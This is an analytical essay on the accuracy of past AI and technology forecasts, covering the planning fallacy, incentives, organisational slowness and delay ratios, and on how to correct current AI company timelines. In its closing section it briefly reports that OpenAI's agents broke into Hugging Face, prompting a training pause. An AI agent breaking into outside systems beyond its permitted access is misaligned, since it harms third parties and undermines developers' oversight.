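People who plan a project tend to add up the steps they can foresee and ignore how long similar projects took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes a team that expected to write a school textbook in about two years. When he asked one member about similar teams, the member recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed at least seven years. The team carried on with its plan, and the book took eight years.

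A plan can be too optimistic even if each step looks likely to go well. If a driverless taxi launch depends on five things, such as software, permits and a supply of cars, and each independently has an 80% chance of being ready on time, there is only about a 33% chance that all five will be ready (0.8⁵).

In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked university students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55, a delay ratio of 1.6. The carmakers' typical ratio is at least twice that, so they probably made other mistakes too.

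The World Economic Forum's surveys provide evidence of the planning fallacy in AI forecasts, because employers overestimated how quickly they would automate their own work and had little reason to exaggerate in a survey. But the planning fallacy can't explain the errors of outside analysts such as Gartner, who had no project of their own to plan, or forecasts that predicted advances later than they happened.

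### Incentives and the press

Companies can gain from a promise before it is due. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup and colleagues review research on how promises about new technology attract money and partners. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao concluded from a study of software announcements that some companies deliberately announced products too early in order to discourage competitors. Missing the date may carry little legal risk, because US law generally protects companies from shareholder lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they attach meaningful warnings.

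The table seems to support this explanation, since the companies selling driverless cars made much less accurate predictions than Brooks. But his "no earlier than" predictions were easier to get right. Amazon is a counterexample. It sold smart speakers and could have gained from hype about voice shopping, yet Bezos said most online purchases would still need a screen.

The press chooses which forecasts people hear. Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and found that the experts the media sought most were more overconfident than their colleagues.

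Muehlhauser suggests in his review that something similar distorted AI's reputation. He concludes that there was real hype between 1956 and 1973, but that later accounts often exaggerate it. The famous quotations come from a few optimists, and he suggests that sceptics had less motivation to write about when human-level AI would arrive. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought human-level machines were more than 50 years away, while 27% expected them within 20.

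He also thinks that the second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. Few people were then predicting human-level AI, and the collection of forecasts he examined includes only three dates for it that individuals published between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers popularised the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, when senior figures warned that expectations were too high. The common story that AI experts have always promised human-level machines within a few years is therefore wrong.

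### Slow organisations

Even a product that works and sells well may change an economy slowly, because its buyers have to reorganise. The economist Paul David described the classic example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, and took about another 20 years to reach half. Owners had built their factories around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. The largest gains came only after they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factories.

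Brooks argues that forecasters confuse the speeds of research, publicity, large-scale use and economic change, and that changing an economy takes more than 50 years. His examples fit the job forecasts, but he chose them to illustrate his argument and didn't measure a full set of technologies. Organisations' slowness to adopt new technology also can't explain why Waymo had so few cars, since its customers only had to download an app.

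### Why language and mathematics came sooner

None of these causes would lead someone to predict too late a date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, make a distinction that may help explain that error. Some goals take "grind", meaning plenty of work and money, while others take "insight", a new idea that nobody can schedule. They think people predict grind fairly well and insight badly. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that has been unsolved since the 19th century. They note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved.

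Some predictions may have failed because forecasters misjudged which problems needed insight and which needed only a lot of routine work. Mathematics seemed to need insight, but more computing power and automatic proof-checking made much of it routine. Forecasters expected driving to be routine, but rare situations kept arising. This explanation fits the record, but nobody has tested it, and it is easy to decide which problems needed insight once the answers are known.

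Armstrong and Sotala also point out that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right. A researcher who predicts a machine mathematician in 35 years won't learn for decades whether they were right.

### The 15-to-25-year pattern

Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions made since 1950 to test the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Of the 62 they attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. One explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem important but can't be proved wrong until late in that person's career. They found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

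Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked the same as other people's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they thought a spreadsheet column showed who was an expert, when it recorded the type of argument. Some people, including Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

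The clustering was weaker but still present in Armstrong's new analysis. Of the predictions by researchers working on general AI, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists and 27% for other AI researchers. That doesn't prove the career explanation, since people who honestly think AI is neither close nor remote would choose similar dates. The pattern also doesn't describe the field as a whole, since respondents to the 2016 survey placed the 50% mark 45 years away.

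In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with others more carefully, in a tournament of 169 people, some specialists and some "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did equally well overall on 38 questions about AI, energy, weapons and other subjects.

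### Did companies believe their own forecasts?

Some company forecasts may have been targets presented as predictions to attract investors and engineers. If so, their failure is weak evidence of how well the speakers understood the technology. A California government memo supports this reading for Tesla. It records a March 2021 call in which a Tesla engineer said Musk's public claims about full autonomy that year did not match engineering reality. The memo shows that people inside the company disagreed with the forecast, but Musk may still have believed it.

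Companies' spending is some evidence that they believed in the technology they were promoting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats investment as a useful signal because investors lose money if they are wrong. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, which is hard to explain if its leaders thought driverless taxis had no chance of succeeding. But a 20% chance of a business worth $100 billion would justify spending up to $20 billion, so the investment doesn't show that they believed the 2019 launch date.

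Internal schedules and budgets from the time would better show whether companies misjudged the work or announced early dates as a sales message. Engineers' private dates would be as early as the public ones in the first case and years later in the second. Anonymous staff polls would provide similar evidence. Until such records appear, the most likely explanation is a mixture, in which companies were optimistic internally but expressed more confidence in public.

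### Bias or chance?

Errors in both directions might also be noise. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that the 2016 survey got the overall pace of progress "just right". Levermore found that moving every date by a factor of only 1.2 in either direction made the forecasts less accurate, so the survey had no strong overall bias as of 2023.

Two opposite biases can cancel out, however. The next table shows the sum of the probabilities that researchers' dates implied for mid-2026, across the 24 tasks with clear outcomes. The last column gives the chance of a result at least as far from the expected number as the actual one, if the probabilities were correct and the tasks independent.

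| Subject | Tasks | Expected | Done | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, code, sound and images | 11 | 7.4 | 10 | 1 in 15 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 in 150 |
| Games | 8 | 5.7 | 3 | 1 in 30 |
| Robotics | 3 | 1.9 | 1 | 3 in 10 |

The overall forecast looks excellent, since researchers expected about 15 successes and machines achieved 16. By subject, chance easily explains the robotics result and might explain the language result, but it doesn't explain the mathematics result well. The games result may partly reflect laboratories losing interest. These odds overstate the evidence against chance, because one advance can complete several tasks at once and because patterns are easier to find when tasks are grouped after the results are in.

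Another tournament on Metaculus avoided the second problem because its organisers wrote four distinct kinds of questions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved and found no bias overall. But forecasters underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated the growth of computing hardware and the number of research papers. This difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Prieto cautions that temporary rises in chip prices caused the biggest hardware misses.

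If the error about software is a lasting bias, it should reappear when new people answer new questions. Forecasters did underestimate progress again in contests for 2022 and 2023, but they have done better more recently. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test in 2025 was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test, so the bias may have shrunk without disappearing.

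Nobody has run an equivalent test on company promises. It would require every dated product announcement from a fixed group of companies, including forgotten announcements like Honda's. If products arrived early about as often as late, the car failures would look like an unrepresentative sample. If most products arrived late, including those few people remember, it would be much harder to attribute the pattern to chance or press coverage.

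## How far should today's AI company forecasts be corrected?

The right correction to an AI company's forecast depends on whether it predicts what software will be able to do or how widely it will be used. Past forecasts of ability often gave dates that were too late, while those of wide use nearly always gave dates that were too early. It can be hard to tell which kind a forecast is. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 could be either, and treating it as one rather than the other moves the expected date by more than six years.

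### What the companies have said

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). These are targets, and Altman said OpenAI might "totally fail" to meet them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the 2028 system as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" (TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

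OpenAI has since used weaker wording. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI "may" be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside its staff. An AI that did 30% of the work would arguably satisfy that sentence without being a true automated researcher, so the fair test of the forecast is the October 2025 wording.

In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included a forecast in a formal submission to the US government and in a summary on its website. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Both documents define powerful AI as systems that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a remote worker does, work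 alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. By August 2026, Anthropic gave no year on its website and expected such systems "in the next few years".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made two other well-known forecasts in spring 2025. In March he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that within a year it might be "writing essentially all of the code". In May he warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In January 2026 he wrote that it would "disrupt" half of those jobs, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). AI can disrupt a job without eliminating it, so the newer forecast will be much harder to prove wrong.

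Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In March 2025 he expected many of the abilities AI still lacked to appear over the next five to ten years, as the field moved towards general AI.

OpenAI's newest forecast is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the company thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027.

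| Source | Forecast or target | Made | Due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | January 2025 | 2025 | Partly right, if read as a forecast |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei | AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2025 | March 2026 | Wrong, if read as a forecast |
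| Anthropic | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge" | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis | Many of AI's missing abilities appear in five to ten years | March 2025 | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Amodei | AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2025 | 2030 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI | "automated AI research intern" | October 2025 | September 2026 | Target met |
| OpenAI | "true automated AI researcher" | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |
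| OpenAI | Very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | November 2025 | 2026 and 2028 | Right, and early |
| OpenAI | "avalanche" of pretraining advances | November 2026 | 2027 | Not gradable as worded |

Four of the ten use "may" or "could". Like "up to" in PwC's and Waymo's forecasts, these words let a company suggest something striking for a given year without being wrong if it doesn't happen.

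### The forecasts already due

Altman's forecast about agents was half right. Coding agents started doing paid work in 2025, but they didn't "materially change the output of companies" in general. Most executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* had seen no effect on productivity.

Amodei's 90% forecast had not come true by September 2025, even at Anthropic. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written that November by the safety research group Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote "probably a majority" of the code that Anthropic's staff committed. It also argued that the share of lines written by AI is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's employees said Claude made them only 20–40% faster, because writing code is only part of a programmer's work.

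OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its intern goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

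People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That doesn't count against the grade, since interns need help too. The October 2025 description was looser. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* says the intern was meant to speed up human research significantly. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since January 2025, though they also had much more computing power.

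One OpenAI forecast was too cautious. In November 2025 the company said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Ten months later its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Measured against the earliest date the forecast allows for a significant discovery, the first day of 2028, the delay ratio is about 0.4. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2023 were also too cautious about mathematics, and working inside a leading laboratory did not prevent OpenAI from making the same mistake.

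### How independent forecasters did

Redwood Research gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI about a 6% chance of coming true. It proposed counting the forecast as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote white-collar jobs.

Redwood Research also worked backwards from March 2027 to estimate what AI would have to do before then. By March 2026, AI would have to succeed at most engineering tasks that take an employee a day. It would have to manage two-week tasks by June and tasks of many months by September, and automate research engineering almost completely by December.

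OpenAI's "few days" in September 2026 falls between the March and June milestones, so AI was about three to six months behind the path. This comparison is rough because it uses one company's progress to test another's forecast. AI had covered five to eight months of the path in eleven months. If it kept that pace, powerful AI would arrive between autumn 2027 and the end of 2028. The forecast would then be wrong, but by much less than a 6% chance might suggest.

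Redwood Research's own forecast was probably too cautious. It expected AI to succeed more often than not by early 2027 at tasks that take an engineer a full workday, but OpenAI reported success with longer tasks months before then. Other independent forecasts for 2025, including those Epoch AI reviewed and the scenario "AI 2027", were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Outsiders avoided Amodei's error about code but were no better than the companies at predicting how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

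### Correcting the March 2028 goal

A reader can correct a forecast by stretching or shrinking the time it allows:

$$\text{corrected date} = \text{date of forecast} + r \times \text{time allowed}$$

Here r is a delay ratio from past forecasts of the same kind. OpenAI set its goal at the end of October 2025 and allowed about 29 months to reach it.

| Reference class | Delay ratio | Corrected date |
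|---|---|---|
| Digital capability: mathematics | 0.2–0.3 | April to July 2026 |
| Digital capability: understanding language | 0.6 | April 2027 |
| OpenAI's own intern goal | About 1 | March 2028 |
| Students finishing their theses | 1.6 | September 2029 |
| Deployment: employers automating their own work | About 2.6 | Early 2032 |
| Deployment: driverless cars | At least 3.3 | October 2033 or later |

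The mathematics dates have already passed, so that ratio no longer applies. If the goal is treated as a forecast of digital capability, the language ratio moves its date 11 months earlier. The date moves at least five and a half years later if the goal is treated as a deployment forecast like the carmakers'.

The factor of 2.6 for employers comes from the World Economic Forum's surveys, in which automation rose by five percentage points in four years instead of the expected 13 points. At that pace, a 13-point rise would take more than ten years.

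Correcting by years instead of ratios gives a date close to the one in the table. The carmakers' gradable forecasts were typically at least five years late, and adding five years to March 2028 gives March 2033.

The driverless-car ratio would probably overcorrect OpenAI's forecast, because OpenAI needs no permits or depots. It is building a tool for its own researchers, who can start using it the day it is ready. The employers are a closer match because they were predicting how fast they would automate their own work, but most of them were waiting for somebody else's technology.

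Some AI research also resembles mathematics, because a computer can check whether a program runs or whether a change to a model improved its score. But researchers can't quickly find out whether they chose the right question to spend a year on. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its researchers' agents wrote.

The tasks that AI can't do will limit how much it speeds up research. If AI takes over a share a of the work and does it s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by

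$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only five times faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and limited computing power may also slow research.

OpenAI's goal of March 2028 needs little correction as a date for a system that can carry out a large research project alone, since OpenAI met its intern goal on time and software has often arrived early. AI probably won't do most of OpenAI's research without people directing it until later, perhaps between 2029 and 2032. That range is a judgement based on the thesis and employer ratios, and it assumes that the system arrives at all.

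Forecasts about the wider economy need the largest correction. The delay ratio for past job forecasts was at least 1.8, which would move the end of Amodei's five-year range from 2030 to 2034 or later.

AI companies could also miss their dates deliberately, which carmakers seldom did. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. Pachocki also expects progress to depend increasingly on whether developers can monitor their systems. If OpenAI held back an automated researcher for safety reasons, the delay would be weak evidence of how well it had judged the technology.

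### What is different now

AI companies can now point to several years of measurements, whereas a carmaker in 2016 could point to a demonstration and a plan. The most striking of these measurements is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, even though they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

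*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed those figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

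OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing its major mathematical results, and that people should expect "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the new rate, but roughly three to four years at the old one. There is no test for "transformative", but the loss is easy to measure, so at least that part of the forecast can be checked.

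Less than a year of data supports the faster rate. OpenAI's 2018 chart of computing power also showed a very steep trend, which ended at about the time the company published it. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that the new trend is steep because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall would partly reflect catching up, and would slow once OpenAI had finished.

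Loss is also an imperfect measure of ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that loss doesn't capture this stage at all.

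The reverse mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss broke sharply from its trend but two broad indices of capability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that a difference in how much models gain from writing longer answers explains the mismatch.

AI capability has accelerated on most measures, but perhaps only once at each company. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four metrics from about the time "reasoning" models appeared. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If each company sped up once, at a different time, a chart of the best model across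 all companies would appear to show repeated acceleration.

The length of software tasks that AI can complete may be the most useful trend for judging OpenAI's goal. METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, then revised that to about every three and a half months based on newer models (*METR Time Horizons*). If OpenAI's "few days" in September 2026 meant three working days, that would grow by March 2028 to three and a half weeks at the slower rate and about five months at the faster one. A large research project usually takes months, so the goal looks achievable at the faster rate and doubtful at the slower one. But both figures are optimistic, because METR's tasks are easier to check than most research.

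Unlike driverless cars, today's AI also helps build its successors. If better models speed up research, the next models will arrive sooner, and extending past trends would underestimate progress. The size of this effect is hard for outsiders to judge. When METR assessed it at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Outsiders may have the same trouble in 2028 when they try to judge whether OpenAI has met its goal.

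Spending is also much larger. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure by October 2025, around 140 times what General Motors spent on Cruise. This investment makes further progress more likely, but it has to pay for itself. Altman said OpenAI would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue a year. If customers adopt AI too slowly to provide that revenue, slow deployment could start to hold back capability, as cost did when growth in computing power slowed after 2018.

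Today's AI companies already have customers, whereas Ford and Lyft were forecasting a service that nobody could yet buy. There is therefore less doubt that people want the product, but it is still uncertain how quickly employers will reorganise around it.

These changes have persuaded some independent forecasters to give earlier dates than OpenAI's own. In "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

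The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, so it can't have chosen its forecast dates to attract customers. But its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The forecast could change quickly if that estimate proved wrong, or if the faster research didn't lead to better models.

### The case that people and organisations set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the opposing case in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its rapid progress to continue, but argue that human and organisational change will determine the pace of its effects more than its capabilities will.

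A hospital that buys a system able to diagnose patients still has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, retrain its staff and persuade insurers to pay. A better model doesn't speed up that work much. On this view, even a correct forecast of what AI can do in 2028 is little help in predicting how most people will be working that year.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers, such as writing proofs and programs, and on open-ended tasks, such as running a company or choosing a research question. If the gap persists, the mathematical results of 2026 are a poor guide to when AI will do most professional work. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most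 neglected defence against AI's risks.

Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates could reply that AI companies are unusually easy to change because their staff already understand the technology. At OpenAI, agents went from doing less work than people to doing three times as much within about three months. An automated researcher might then find ways to train models on open-ended tasks too. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that the rest of the economy would still have to adopt the results, and that more work does not necessarily mean more progress.

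The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests signs that should make people reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would support short timelines for AI research without showing that a bank or a hospital could change as quickly, so Kapoor and colleagues could accept both and still expect slow economic effects.

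The 2016–2019 record partly supports each side. The AI companies and the AI Futures Project can point to mathematics, language and code, where researchers' forecast dates were often years too late, and to the few people at OpenAI who saw how much one general method improved with more computing power. Kapoor and colleagues can point to driverless cars, voice shopping and job losses, where none of the 12 gradable forecasts by companies and analysts fully came true. Radiology is particularly good evidence for their view, because AI tools improved and employers still wanted more radiologists.

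The spread of ChatGPT is harder for Kapoor and colleagues to explain, because hundreds of millions of people changed their habits within three years. But most of them did so as individuals, without needing an employer or regulator to change anything.
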